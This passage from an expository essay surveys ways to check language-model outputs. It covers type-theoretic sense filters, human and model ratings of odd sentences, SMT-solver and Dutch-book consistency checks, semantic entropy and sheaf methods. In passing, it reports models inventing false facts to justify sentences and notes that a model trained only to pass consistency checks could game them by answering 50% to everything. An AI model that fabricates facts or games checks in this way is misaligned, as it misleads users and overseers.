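4. "The sergeant barked" still fails. Making *human* a subsort of *dog* would be a mistake, because every predicate that applies to dogs would then apply to people. Instead, the dictionary entry for "barked" includes a coercion, *c*, of type *human* → *dog*, which the program may use when the sorts clash. The translation is *barked*(*c*(*the sergeant*)), which has type *t*.

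| System | The dog barked | The poodle barked | The sergeant barked | The table barked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One type for all entities** | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| **Separate sorts** | Accept | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| **Sorts and subsorts** | Accept | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| **Subsorts and a coercion** | Accept | Accept | Accept | Reject |

The last row agrees with most people's judgement, but the coercion only permits the sentence. The notation doesn't imply that the sergeant shouted, so the author would have to add that separately.

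*A Type Theoretical Framework for Natural Language Semantics* (Retoré, 2013) describes a fuller version of the system that also controls how coercions combine. "Liverpool" has the sort *town*, and its dictionary entry has coercions to a place, to the people who live there and to a football club. The coercion to a football club is rigid, so a sentence that uses it cannot also use another sense of the word. The other two are flexible and can be used together. The system therefore accepts "Liverpool is vast and voted last Sunday", which refers to the place and the people. It rejects "Liverpool voted and won" when "won" is said of the football club, because the sentence also refers to the people.

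Retoré attaches most coercions to individual words because words with the same sort can behave differently. In French, "classe" and "promotion" both refer to a group of pupils, but only "classe" can also refer to the room where they have their lessons. Whoever writes the dictionary therefore has to know how people use each word. Retoré starts with sentences that people accept or reject and aims to build a system that classifies them the same way. He says he is not trying to settle which sentences are correct. Such a dictionary can apply human judgements very quickly, but people have to make those judgements first.

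It is also unclear which sorts to use. Retoré lists several options, from a handful of broad kinds, such as events and physical objects, to a separate sort for every common noun. An intermediate option is to use the classifiers of languages such as Chinese and Japanese, which are special words for classes of nouns. A language may have 100 to 400 of them. Even a large set can be too coarse. Hebrew has a verb for picking grapes that does not apply to dates, and another for putting on socks that does not apply to gloves, so a Hebrew dictionary would need sorts for grapes and socks.

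Signatures have exceptions too. Luuk (2016), in *Modeling selectional restrictions in a relational type system*, considers the idea that "read" requires a physical object containing information. But people also read minds, and programs read data. Luuk argues against excluding such uses as metaphors, because metaphor is too common and is a matter of degree. He suggests replacing the requirement that the object be physical with a statistical correlation, since most things that people read are physical. A checker could then treat a non-physical object as a reason for suspicion, but not for rejection. His system covers only a tiny fragment of language.

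### The Tractarian filter

One proposal, the Tractarian filter, would apply sorts and signatures to everything a language model writes. It takes its name from the *Tractatus* and has two formal rules:

- Rule 1: a sentence *s* is well-formed if and only if ⟦*s*⟧ ≠ ∅, where ⟦*s*⟧ is the set of possible worlds in which *s* is true.
- Rule 2: a sentence *F*(*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ) is well-formed if and only if σ(*a*ᵢ) = σᵢ for every *i*, where σ(*a*ᵢ) is the sort of the name *a*ᵢ and σᵢ is the sort that the predicate *F* requires in that position.

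According to the proposal, the other rules imply a third, that every well-formed sentence is a tautology (true in every world), a contradiction (true in none) or an empirical claim (true in some worlds but not others).

A parser would remove any text that broke the rules as the model wrote it. A smaller model, trained only on text that had passed, would also judge each clause. If the two models disagreed, the system would switch to a cautious standard reply. Developers would train later models only on text that had passed. The proposal presents this as a first layer of safety that uses few resources, but lies and dangerous instructions can have correctly matched sorts. It includes no implementation or trial, so only the rules can be assessed.

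The first and third rules conflict. A contradiction is true in no possible world, so ⟦*s*⟧ is empty and rule 1 rejects it, but rule 3 counts it as well-formed. The *Tractatus* avoids this conflict by describing tautologies and contradictions as "without sense" but "not nonsensical", in the Wittgenstein Project's translation. It compares their place in logic to that of zero in arithmetic.

The conflict would matter in practice. The classic proof that there is no largest prime begins by supposing that there is one. On the usual view, no possible world contains a largest prime, so rule 1 would block the first line of a correct proof. It would block "2 + 2 = 5" for the same reason, so in mathematics it would test for truth instead of sense. Also, no program can decide, for every sentence of a sufficiently expressive logic, whether it could be true.

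An author could repair rule 1 by requiring only that a sentence divide the possible worlds into those where it is true and those where it is not, even if one group is empty. Contradictions would then pass, as rule 3 requires. But the repaired rule gives no method for recognising a sentence that fails to divide the worlds, so identifying nonsense would depend entirely on rule 2.

Rule 2 requires the sorts to be equal, so it rejects "the poodle barked" because "poodle" is a subsort of the required sort. An easy fix is to accept subsorts too. Statements about sorts themselves are harder to handle. If "is a number" accepts only numbers, then "seven is a number" passes, but "a table is not a number" fails because of a mismatch, although it is true. Wittgenstein might have accepted this result, since he regarded even "1 is a number" as senseless. Retoré avoids the problem by keeping the general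 type *e* alongside the sorts, so that a predicate such as "is a number" can apply to anything.

The rule also covers only simple sentences, in which a predicate applies directly to names. If the filter checked every clause of a longer sentence, it would reject "John dreamt that the number two was green", which makes sense, and any explanation of category mistakes that contained an example.

Checking text as it appears causes further trouble, because a later phrase can change the category an earlier one belongs to. "The number two is green" looks like a category mistake until the model adds "and the number three is red, so take the green bus to the station", which shows that "the number two" is a bus. A filter that removes the first clause immediately would delete a sensible statement before the explanation appears.

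Finally, rule 2 needs a catalogue of sorts and signatures for both everyday and technical language. The proposal requires the catalogue to be complete because nonsense could get through wherever an entry was missing. But new names appear every day. If the filter rejects names it does not recognise, it will block a sensible sentence about a medicine that went on sale last week, and if it accepts them, it could let through nonsense that contains them.

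Someone must also decide what goes into the catalogue. In the proposal's example, the filter would reject "The Absolute prefers symmetry" because the sort of "the Absolute" does not match the signature of "prefers". But it would do so only if whoever wrote the catalogue had excluded that match, and a philosopher who writes about the Absolute might have allowed it. Similarly, someone who agreed with Ryle could write a catalogue that makes the filter reject the theory that mind and body are separate things. The program would then enforce one side of a dispute without any evidence about it.

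### How much odd text is pure nonsense?

A strict checker is only useful if most of what it rejects makes no sense. In *Finding Sense in Nonsense with Generated Contexts*, Olsen and Padó (2026) examined 200 sentences that other researchers had collected as examples of odd or impossible English. They took 40 at random from each of five datasets.

| Dataset | Type of oddity | Example |
|---|---|---|
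| **ADEPT** | An added adjective makes the sentence impossible | "Dead ice is melted." |
| **BLiMP** | A lifeless thing does something that only a living thing can do | "Every pie knows Eva." |
| **PAP** | The subject, verb and object are an implausible combination | "The moon revolves the album." |
| **CConS** | The sizes of two things do not fit | "A plane entered a car." |
| **Cusp** | Altering a metaphor has spoiled it | "The date was a bus." |

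Olsen and Padó wanted to separate anomalous sentences, which can make sense in the right context, from pure nonsense. They asked two language models, Phi 4 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B, to describe in a few sentences a context in which each sentence would make sense. Sixteen people recruited online then rated the sentences from 1 ("nonsensical") to 7 ("makes sense"), first alone and then with one of the contexts. Each sentence received four ratings alone and four with a context, two for each model's context.

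Even without a context, the raters used the whole scale almost evenly. Both raters gave the top score to 36% of the ADEPT sentences, including "An entangled mammal plays". BLiMP, whose sentences are the most like category mistakes, was the only dataset where 1 was the most common score and 7 the least common. Phi's contexts raised the average score from about 3.9 to 5.3, and Llama's raised it to 5.4, with similar increases for all five datasets. "The thunderstorm runs the portrait" went from 1 to 6 after Llama described lightning flashes that made the objects in a picture seem to run. "The posterity conducts the origin" did not make more sense with either model's context.

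The share of sentences counted as pure nonsense fell from 45.5% to 24.5%, or 49 of 200. Even the lower figure is probably too high. Only 56 of the roughly 800 ratings with a context (7%) were 1, so the count seems to include any sentence that a single rater scored 1. If all four raters had to score a sentence 1, at most 14 would count as pure nonsense.

The raters agreed only weakly, with a Kendall's tau of 0.164 both with and without a context. This measure is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. No checker can match people's judgement closely when people differ this much. The raters also saw no irrelevant contexts for comparison, so some of the increase may have come from reading the sentence again, or from guessing that the context was supposed to help. On the other hand, each sentence had only two contexts, and a better writer might have found contexts in which more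 of the sentences made sense.

Olsen and Padó also used the two models as judges. Both gave sentences without a context much lower scores than people did. Llama's most common score was 1 and Phi's was 2, even though both models could usually invent a context that satisfied human raters. The comparison may be slightly unfair, because people alternated between sentences with and without contexts and may have begun to imagine contexts themselves. Adding a context affected Llama's scores in much the same way as people's, while Phi's scores rose above people's. Neither model clearly gave higher scores to its own contexts. Both are small models, from 2024 and 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of how the largest current models would judge the same sentences.

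A checker strict enough to reject everything in the five datasets would be wrong most of the time by the raters' standard. Olsen and Padó point out that the same applies to the filters that developers use to clean training text.

### Can a model supply the coercions?

Nobody can list every coercion in advance, but language models may have learned enough from text to supply them. In *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models*, Bonial, Post and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on a common coercion, in which the name of a container stands for its contents. English speakers say "Mary drained the bottle" to mean that she drank its contents, but using the contents to stand for the container, as in "Mary broke the wine", sounds wrong. With familiar words, the models preferred the normal direction in 66% to 99% of cases.

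The models might have remembered common phrases, so the researchers repeated the test with invented nouns. Four sentences showed that a "glempkit" was something a person could rinse, cork and lift by the rim, and the fifth was "Then he sipped the glempkit". The alternative described a "tropmir" as a substance and ended with someone chipping it. Two people who took the test preferred sipping the glempkit 94% of the time. Qwen3-32B did so in 85% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 75%, while the other five models ranged from 49% to 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. The comparison between models is rough, because the researchers asked some models to choose a sentence and measured which sentence other models gave a higher probability.

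So the better models can apply a coercion to a word they have never seen. Bonial and colleagues also tested whether models avoid unusual combinations. English speakers say "the sleeping cat" but avoid "the asleep cat", and earlier research found that they also avoid this order with invented adjectives of the same form, such as "asneld". GPT-5.4 followed the convention for real adjectives. With invented ones, it chose to put the adjective before the noun 75% of the time for words like "asneld" and 65% of the time for other words, which is the reverse of the human pattern. When asked which class an invented adjective belonged to, the models were almost always right, but they did not use the class when choosing a sentence.

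Bonial and colleagues suggest that text contains many examples of coercion but no record of the combinations that writers avoided. This is only indirect evidence about sense checks, since "the asleep cat" breaks a convention but is easy to understand. It still suggests that a model may learn to extend words to new uses more readily than it learns when not to.

### Strict types or free coercion

A checker with strict types rejects figurative language. It would reject a critic's description of a poem as "pregnant", meaning full of ideas, and a waiter's remark that "the ham sandwich left without paying". A developer can add a coercion for each of these, but only after someone has noticed the false rejection, so the checker will always lack coercions for new metaphors.

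Adding coercions freely causes the opposite problem, because they combine. Suppose the entry for "table" has a coercion *d* from a table to the people sitting at it, which a restaurant would need for "table seven wants the bill". The entry for "barked" already has a coercion *c* from people to dogs. Both are sensible, but together they give *barked*(*c*(*d*(*the table*))). This has type *t*, so the system now accepts "the table barked", its original example of nonsense. The sentence can even reasonably mean that the diners shouted at the waiter.

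A language model can make almost any sentence seem to make sense by inventing a context for it. In Olsen and Padó's experiment, models often placed the sentence in a fantasy or another kind of story, where pies can know people and storms can run portraits. Sometimes a model made up a fact instead. One output described "Small bush wins no more" as an expression from poker, but Olsen and Padó found no trace of it online. A checker that accepted this explanation would pass a nonsensical sentence on the basis of a false claim.

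Part of the difficulty is that these tests check whether a sentence makes sense in some context, while a user needs to know whether it makes sense in the context where it appeared. "The thunderstorm runs the portrait" might suit a ghost story, but not a weather forecast. A checker could therefore allow only coercions that the surrounding text supports, and show the user which interpretation it relied on. But working out what that text supports requires the everyday knowledge that sorts and signatures were supposed to make unnecessary.

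### Typing a narrow domain

The best reply is to fix the context in advance by limiting what the system can talk about. Retoré says that a specific task may need its own set of sorts, and a small set is much easier to get right. For example, a program that sells train tickets might have sorts for trains, stations, times, passengers and prices, and a predicate *departs*(*train*, *station*, *time*). If a language model produces *departs*(*the 9:15*, *Tuesday*, *Leeds*), the checker rejects it because Tuesday is not a station and Leeds is not a time.

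The objections to a general filter are much weaker here. With 30 predicates of at most three places each, the author has at most 90 places to fill in, and can add a new station to the list when it opens. Strict types do little harm because a ticketing program doesn't have to write metaphors. If the checker rejects something sensible, the program can prompt the model again. The author can also choose a fixed notation for the program's output, so the checker doesn't have to parse English sentences first.

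The remaining check tests only whether categories fit, so it misses any mistake that uses a term of the right sort. For example, *departs*(*the 9:15*, *Leeds*, *9:15*) passes even if the train leaves from York. A designer could add a separate sort for the stations where each train stops, but that would copy the timetable into the type system, which would then have to change whenever the timetable did.

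The author also controls only how the program writes, not how passengers write. A passenger's complaint that "the 9:15 was a zoo" makes sense, but a checker that applied the same signatures to incoming messages would reject it because a train is not a zoo.

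## Can an output be checked against itself?

The ticketing program's statement *departs*(*the 9:15*, *Leeds*, *9:15*) fits its signature even if it is false. But suppose the program tells another passenger that the same train leaves York at 9:15. A train can't leave both stations at once, so anyone who sees both answers can tell without a timetable that at least one is wrong.

This sort of check is attractive when nobody knows the right answer. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed it for AI systems that outperform people and for questions about the future. The method uses questions whose correct answers must follow some rule. For example, the probabilities that an event will happen and that it won't must add up to 1. If the model's answers break the rule, at least one of them is wrong. Software testers have long checked ordinary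 programs in the same way, and they call it metamorphic testing.

### Can all the claims be true?

The logical version of the check translates claims into formulas and tests whether they are consistent. Suppose a model makes four claims about somebody's day:

1. The meeting is before lunch: *m* < *l*
2. Lunch is at noon: *l* = 12
3. The meeting is at 2 pm: *m* = 14
4. Six people are coming to the meeting: *n* = 6

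Any two of these claims can be true together. Claims 1 and 3, for example, are both true if lunch is late. But claims 1 and 2 together put the meeting before 12:00, and claim 3 puts it at 14:00, so the four claims can't all be true.

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver is a program that automates this test by looking for values that make every formula true. According to *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026), a solver usually has two parts. One handles the logical structure, such as "and", "or" and "not", and the other handles a particular subject, such as arithmetic.

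*Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (2026) applies solvers to a series of answers from a language model. The program adds each new answer to the formulas it already has and runs the solver again. If the formulas have become inconsistent, the solver returns an "unsat core", a group of answers that conflict on their own. In the example, the core would be claims 1 to 3. The user could then ignore the number of people at the meeting, but still wouldn't know which of the three claims is wrong.

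A solver can also detect when the premises of an argument contradict each other. The usual way to prove a conclusion with a solver is to show that its negation contradicts the premises, but if the premises are themselves contradictory, this works for any conclusion. *Sequent-Prover* (2026) describes a small model trained to use a solver, and gives an example with twelve facts and twelve rules about seven people. A program that tested only the negation would have reported a proof, but the model also tested the conclusion and found that both were impossible. It then tested the premises alone and found them inconsistent.

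The weak point of checking an output with a solver is the translation into formal logic. *Grammars of Formal Uncertainty* (2025) shows four translations by language models of one question, which asks whether more people are related to Genghis Khan or to Julius Caesar. One translation sets the numbers at 16 and 1, while another requires at least 1,000,000 and at most 500,000. All four also assume the answer, that Genghis Khan has more. If a solver finds such formulas consistent, it has shown only that the answer is possible.

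Rules with exceptions cause false rejections. If a solver treats "birds fly" as "all birds fly", for example, it will report a contradiction when the output also says that Tweety the penguin can't fly. *LLMs as ASP Programmers* (2026) compares SMT solvers with answer set programming, a logical language in which a program can withdraw conclusions. On one set of problems about rules with exceptions, a system got 92.9% right with answer set programming and 35.8%, barely better than guessing, with an SMT solver. The SMT solver version did better on puzzles with fixed constraints.

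Some contradictions are also hard to find. Suppose three people each say they shook hands with exactly one of the other two. Any two of them can be right, but not all three, because every handshake involves two people, so the counts must add up to an even number. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) discusses large puzzles of this type, called Tseitin formulas. No single part of such a puzzle looks wrong, and both solvers and language models struggle with them. For some of these puzzles, one standard method needs proofs whose length grows exponentially with the size of the puzzle.

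### Probabilities that guarantee a loss

Forecasts can conflict without any of them being plainly false. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.6 to rain tomorrow and 0.5 to no rain. A ticket that pays 1.00 if it rains is then worth 0.60 to the forecaster, and one that pays 1.00 if it stays dry is worth 0.50. If the forecaster buys both for 1.10, exactly one will pay, so the forecaster loses 0.10 whatever the weather.

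If the two probabilities were 0.4 and 0.5, the other person would buy both tickets from the forecaster for 0.90 and collect 1.00. The forecaster can avoid a guaranteed loss only if the probabilities add up to 1.

The same reasoning works for other relations between events. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) gives the example of a candidate who might win an election by at least 1% or at least 5% of the vote. Winning by at least 5% implies winning by at least 1%, so it can't be more probable. If a forecaster gives 0.3 to a margin of at least 1% and 0.4 to a margin of at least 5%, someone can sell the forecaster a ticket on the larger margin for 0.40 and buy one on the smaller margin for 0.30. The forecaster then starts with a loss of 0.10.

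| Result | Forecaster receives | Forecaster pays out | Total, including the 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wins by 5% or more** | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.10 |
| **Wins by 1% to 5%** | 0 | 1.00 | −1.10 |
| **Anything else** | 0 | 0 | −0.10 |

A set of forecasts is coherent if at least one assignment of probabilities to all the possible outcomes agrees with every forecast. A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) uses the mathematician Bruno de Finetti's theorem that a set of forecasts is coherent if and only if nobody can make a Dutch book against it.

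Multiplying the stakes by ten also multiplies the loss by ten, so the size of a loss means nothing unless the stakes are limited. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) avoids the problem by counting only how often a model's probabilities allow a Dutch book. Andrews and Sarkar instead limit the total stake to 1. In the rain example, each ticket then has a stake of 0.50 and the loss is 0.05. The loss equals the smallest change that would repair the forecasts, since moving each by 0.05 gives 0.55 and 0.45.

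### Asking strong models related questions

Fluri and colleagues began with chess, where programs already play far better than people. The program Leela Chess Zero rates a position from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. If a position has no pawns and no possibility of castling, turning or reflecting the board should not change the rating. In a test of 200,000 random positions, the ratings differed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of cases and by more than 0.75 in 0.02%. The researchers also checked whether Leela's rating stayed the same after it played its recommended move. In one position from a master-level game, it gave Black a 68% chance of winning before the move and 0% after.

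Giving Leela eight times as much search reduced failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6. However, a program that looked for difficult positions found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling. A low failure rate on ordinary cases may therefore be weak evidence about what failures an opponent could find.

The researchers also put 380 forecasting questions, in a total of 1,220 variants, to GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. They scored each violation from 0 to 1 and counted those above 0.2 as strong.

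| Check | Rule | Strong violations, GPT-3.5-turbo | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Negation** | The probabilities of an event and its negation add up to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| **Paraphrase** | Rewording a question does not change the probability | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| **Monotonicity** | Some quantities can only move one way, such as the 100 metres record | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| **Bayes' rule** | P(*A* given *B*) × P(*B*) = P(*B* given *A*) × P(*A*) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

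Both sides of the last rule calculate the probability that *A* and *B* both happen. GPT-4 was much more consistent than the older model on the simpler rules but only slightly better on this one. Randomness explains only part of the inconsistency. When the researchers repeated a question in exactly the same words, the variation in the answers accounted for less than 20% of the strong violations they had found with paraphrases.

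In a third experiment, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to each of 1,560 suspects. The researchers then made the suspects' criminal records better or worse and asked again. In 78 cases (5%), the model refused bail on the original record but granted it on the worse one. A rule under which an extra crime helps a suspect is hard to defend, even though people can disagree about who should get bail.

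These models are now old. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, extended the work to ten rules and eight models, including o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time. They counted a violation as a failure if it was at least as bad as giving an event a probability of 0.6 and its negation 0.5. On two sets of questions, o1-mini failed the negation check 58% and 52% of the time.

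Paleka and colleagues also compared consistency with accuracy, measured by the Brier score. This score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). More consistent models tended to be more accurate, with overall correlations of 0.62 and 0.49 on the two sets of questions. The correlations were 0.92 and 0.71 for a rule about conditional probability, but 0.60 and −0.36 for negation. More capable models probably do better at both tasks, which would explain part of the relationship.

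If consistency caused accuracy, making a model more consistent should improve its forecasts. Paleka and colleagues tested this by asking GPT-4o-mini related questions and adjusting its probabilities to fit a rule more closely. This made the model more consistent on that rule, but did not reliably improve its consistency on other rules or its accuracy. They point out that a forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes several of the checks, including negation and paraphrase. A developer who trains a model only to pass such checks could end up with a forecaster like that.

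Training for accuracy doesn't improve every kind of consistency. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) applies Paleka's consistency checks to a small model before and after training on forecasting questions. The average violation fell by 75% for the rule about "*A* and *B*" and by 67% for the rule that an event cannot be more probable than its consequences, but rose by 46% for the negation rule.

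Andrews and Sarkar tested fifteen models on share prices. They showed each model a share's returns over the past 60 days, then asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in a particular range. Each model answered 14 such questions per share, in separate sessions. The guaranteed profit from betting against a model's answers averaged from 0.002 to 0.199 per unit staked, a nearly hundredfold range, while the models' Brier scores varied only from 0.197 to 0.216. The two measures still ranked the models similarly, with a correlation of 0.91.

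The prompt also had a large effect on coherence. Telling GPT-OSS-120B, the study's main model, how often past returns had fallen in each range made it more coherent. Suggesting a forecasting procedure or adding a news headline made it less coherent, and irrelevant details could increase incoherence tenfold. A consistency score therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model, and a developer who uses tidy test questions may overestimate the model's consistency.

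*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* reports that a model's forecasts can become both more consistent and more accurate. Its method collects related forecasts and reconciles them using the model's written reasoning as well as the probabilities. The reasoning can contain evidence about which forecast is wrong, which may explain why this method succeeded when adjusting the probabilities alone did not.

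### Asking the same question again

A language model chooses its tokens partly at random, so you can check its consistency by asking it one question several times. If the answer is different each time, the model probably can't answer the question reliably. The same answer can be worded in many ways, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", so *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) groups the answers by meaning before measuring how much they vary. It uses a language model to test whether two answers each imply the other, and puts them in the same group if they do.

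If *p*ₖ is the share of answers in group *k*, then

semantic entropy = −Σ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ

Suppose a model gives ten answers, which fall into groups of 7, 2 and 1. The shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so the semantic entropy is

−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80

Entropy is measured here in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Ten answers with the same meaning have an entropy of 0, and ten with ten different meanings have an entropy of ln 10, or about 2.30. The three birthdays DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai were all different, so their entropy is ln 3, or about 1.10, the highest possible for three answers. The standard version of the measure also uses the probabilities the model gives to its answers, but Farquhar and colleagues found that this simpler version performs similarly.

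The test covered six models and five sets of questions, with each entropy calculated from ten answers. The main measure was the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy calculated without grouping answers by meaning and 0.698 for the model's own estimate of whether its answer was true. A detector that ranks about four in five such pairs correctly is useful for deciding which answers to check, but it will still accept many wrong answers and reject many right ones.

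Some of the errors come from the grouping. The researchers asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and one answer was "1998" while others were "1 October 1998". The year alone does not imply the exact date, so the program put the answers in different groups and wrongly treated the model as uncertain. Whether the difference between a year and an exact date matters depends on why the user asked.

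Asking the same question ten times also takes about ten times as much computation. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) presents a statistical method that performs just as well with 41% fewer answers on average.

Other researchers have varied the wording of the prompt. Ganesh and Shokri (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, found that this produced over 50% inconsistency on tests such as Med-HALT, a set of medical questions. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) distinguishes errors that disappear when the prompt is reworded from errors that recur under every wording. It calls the recurring errors "confabulation", a term Farquhar and colleagues use for errors that vary at random. If rewording corrects an answer, the model could already produce the right one without new information. A checker that varies the wording could therefore catch some errors that a model repeats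 whenever it gets exactly the same prompt.

### When the parts fit but the whole does not

Sheaf theory is the mathematics of combining local information into a whole. Suppose several people each map part of a town. If their maps agree wherever they overlap, they should combine into exactly one map of the town. This is the sheaf condition. *Applied Sheaf Theory For Multi-agent Artificial Intelligence (Reinforcement Learning) Systems* (Schmid, 2025) divides it into two parts. "Gluing" means matching pieces always combine into a whole, and "locality" means they can't combine into two different wholes.

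Three statements show how the pieces can fail to match:

- X equals Y.
- Y equals Z.
- X differs from Z.

Let X, Y and Z each be 0 or 1, and consider three statements: X equals Y, Y equals Z, and X does not equal Z. Any two can hold together. The first two hold if all the letters are 0, the first and third hold if X and Y are 0 and Z is 1, and the last two hold if Y and Z are 0 and X is 1. But the first two imply that X equals Z, so the three cannot all hold. If we choose values that satisfy each statement separately, at least two of the statements will have different values for a letter they share, so we can't combine the choices.

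Checking one letter at a time would not reveal the problem, because each statement allows each of its letters to be either 0 or 1. An SMT solver would find it immediately, so sheaves aren't necessary for contradictions like this one. They may be more useful when agreement is a matter of degree, because they can measure how much the pieces disagree and where.

Grant and Wang (2026), in *Gluing Local Contexts into Global Meaning*, use sheaves to study what happens inside language models. They take two sentences with the same meaning, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and "Paris is home to the Eiffel Tower", and compare the numbers the model computes for each, looking for features that hardly change between paraphrases. They prove that, in the simplest case, the sheaf calculation reduces to an ordinary covariance matrix of the differences between paraphrases, so a researcher could do it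 without sheaves.

Grant and Wang's experiments are more informative than the theory in that case. Across eight models, facts were identified an average of 17.1 percentage points more accurately with 20 stable features than with the features left by LEACE, a method for erasing a concept from a model. The comparison favors the stable features, since LEACE has a different purpose. Using all the paraphrases of a fact together added another 6.5 points. Grant and Wang also built a measure that compares paraphrases across several layers of a model, where the sheaf calculation no longer reduces to a covariance. Its ranking of six models nearly matched their ranking by how badly random interference damaged their recall of facts. Six models is a small sample, and none of these experiments tests whether an output makes sense.

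Olivieri and Hernández (2026) come closer to checking a set of claims in *Sheaf-Theoretic Transport and Obstruction for Detecting Scientific Theory Shift in AI Agents*. They ask when a scientific theory needs new concepts and when it only needs adjusting. For example, adding velocities works at low speeds but fails near the speed of light. Their program fits a theory to low and high speeds separately, then compares the results at the speeds in between. It combines any disagreement with other faults, such as a poor fit to the data, into a single score. On a set of small artificial problems, the change the researchers intended usually had the best score. They do not claim that the program can handle open scientific questions.

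In *PAGR*, Wang and Wu (2026) describe a system that finds facts for a language model to use and separates facts that have a source or a proof from those that a learned model merely suggests. They prove that replacing the learned parts cannot change what counts as a certified fact, and that if the measured disagreement among the retrieved facts is zero, certain rules about combining relations must hold. But they call the system a "mathematical blueprint" and state that agreement among the retrieved facts does not prove that they are true.

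Schmid's prospectus explains existing mathematics and sets out a 42-month research plan, with the last six months for applying and evaluating the methods. It is evidence of interest in sheaves, but not evidence that they improve AI systems.

In *Document Understanding, Measurement, and Manipulation Using Category Theory*, Claypoole, Gong and colleagues (2025) at the research institute SRI use category theory, a branch of mathematics, to represent a document as a set of questions and answers, with a link wherever one answer settles another question. The links should form chains, so if answer A settles question B, and answer B settles question C, then answer A should settle question C. The researchers propose training models to respect these chains. An earlier, looser SRI measure, described in the institute's *Does artificial intelligence really understand us?*, tested whether a model's background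 knowledge matched its ability to answer further questions. A model that knows mountains are tall should be able to answer harder questions about mountains, but it breaks no rule of logic if it can't.

### Consistent mistakes

The main objection to all these methods is that a false account can be consistent. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150%. Nobody can make a Dutch book against these forecasts, although anyone can win money by betting against them and waiting for the actual prices. A solver will accept an invented biography if its dates fit together, and the sheaf condition will hold for a set of maps that all put the station in the same wrong street.

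Sampling has an equivalent problem when the model repeats an error. If all ten answers give the same wrong date, they form one group with an entropy of zero, as ten correct answers would. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not help with such errors, which can occur when the training text contains a common misconception.

Repeated errors are common. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) measures how often all the sampled answers had the same meaning when models answered a question wrongly. The figure ranged from 39% on a set of ambiguous questions to 99% on summaries of financial documents. Token probabilities often showed some remaining uncertainty, but 21% to 56% of these repeated errors looked more certain than a typical correct answer. Ganesh and Shokri conclude that methods for detecting false statements "detect consistency, not correctness".

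A single failed consistency check still proves that at least one of a model's answers is wrong, although a model that passes every check may be wrong throughout. Fluri and colleagues make the same distinction. People can show that a model is wrong in this way even if it knows far more about the subject than they do, as in the chess experiment.

The proof holds only if the rule behind it is correct. If a paraphrase subtly changes the question, or a formalisation leaves out an exception, two correct answers can appear to conflict. Fluri and colleagues checked their paraphrases by hand for this reason, but acknowledge that they may have missed some faulty ones. Even a sound check does not show which answer is wrong. If the ticketing program has the 9:15 leaving both Leeds and York at 9:15, someone still has to check the timetable.

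## Can an output be checked against written rules or a proof?

For many computations, checking an answer takes less work than finding it. A short, simple program can then check the output of a complicated program or of a language model whose workings nobody fully understands. The checking program needs a specification, which is an explicit statement of the requirements an output must meet. In some mathematical tasks this is a single equation, but most requests to language models don't come with a specification, so somebody has to write it.

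### Checking a product without multiplying

A matrix is a grid of numbers. Multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices *A* and *B* by the method taught in schools takes *n*³ multiplications, or a billion if *n* is 1,000. Suppose a program returns a matrix *C* and claims that it is the product. Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to test this claim in 1977, which Karlin, Alexandrova and Lei (2013), in *CSE525*, present as follows:

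1. Choose a random list *r* of *n* numbers, each of them 0 or 1 with equal probability.
2. Multiply *B* by *r*, then multiply *A* by the result.
3. Multiply *C* by *r*.
4. Accept *C* if the two results are the same.

The test multiplies a matrix by a list three times, without computing *AB*. Each step takes *n*² multiplications, so one trial takes three million multiplications when *n* is 1,000.

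For example, let *A* have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let *B* have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the program returns 51 instead of 50. There are four possible lists.

| *r* | *A*(*Br*) | *Cr* | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| **(0, 0)** | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Accept |
| **(1, 0)** | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Accept |
| **(0, 1)** | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Reject |
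| **(1, 1)** | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Reject |

Half of the lists expose the error, and Karlin and colleagues prove that at least half always will. If any entry in column *j* of *C* is wrong, changing the *j*th number in *r* from 0 to 1 while the others stay fixed changes the gap between the two results by the size of the error. The gap can therefore be zero for at most one of the two values.

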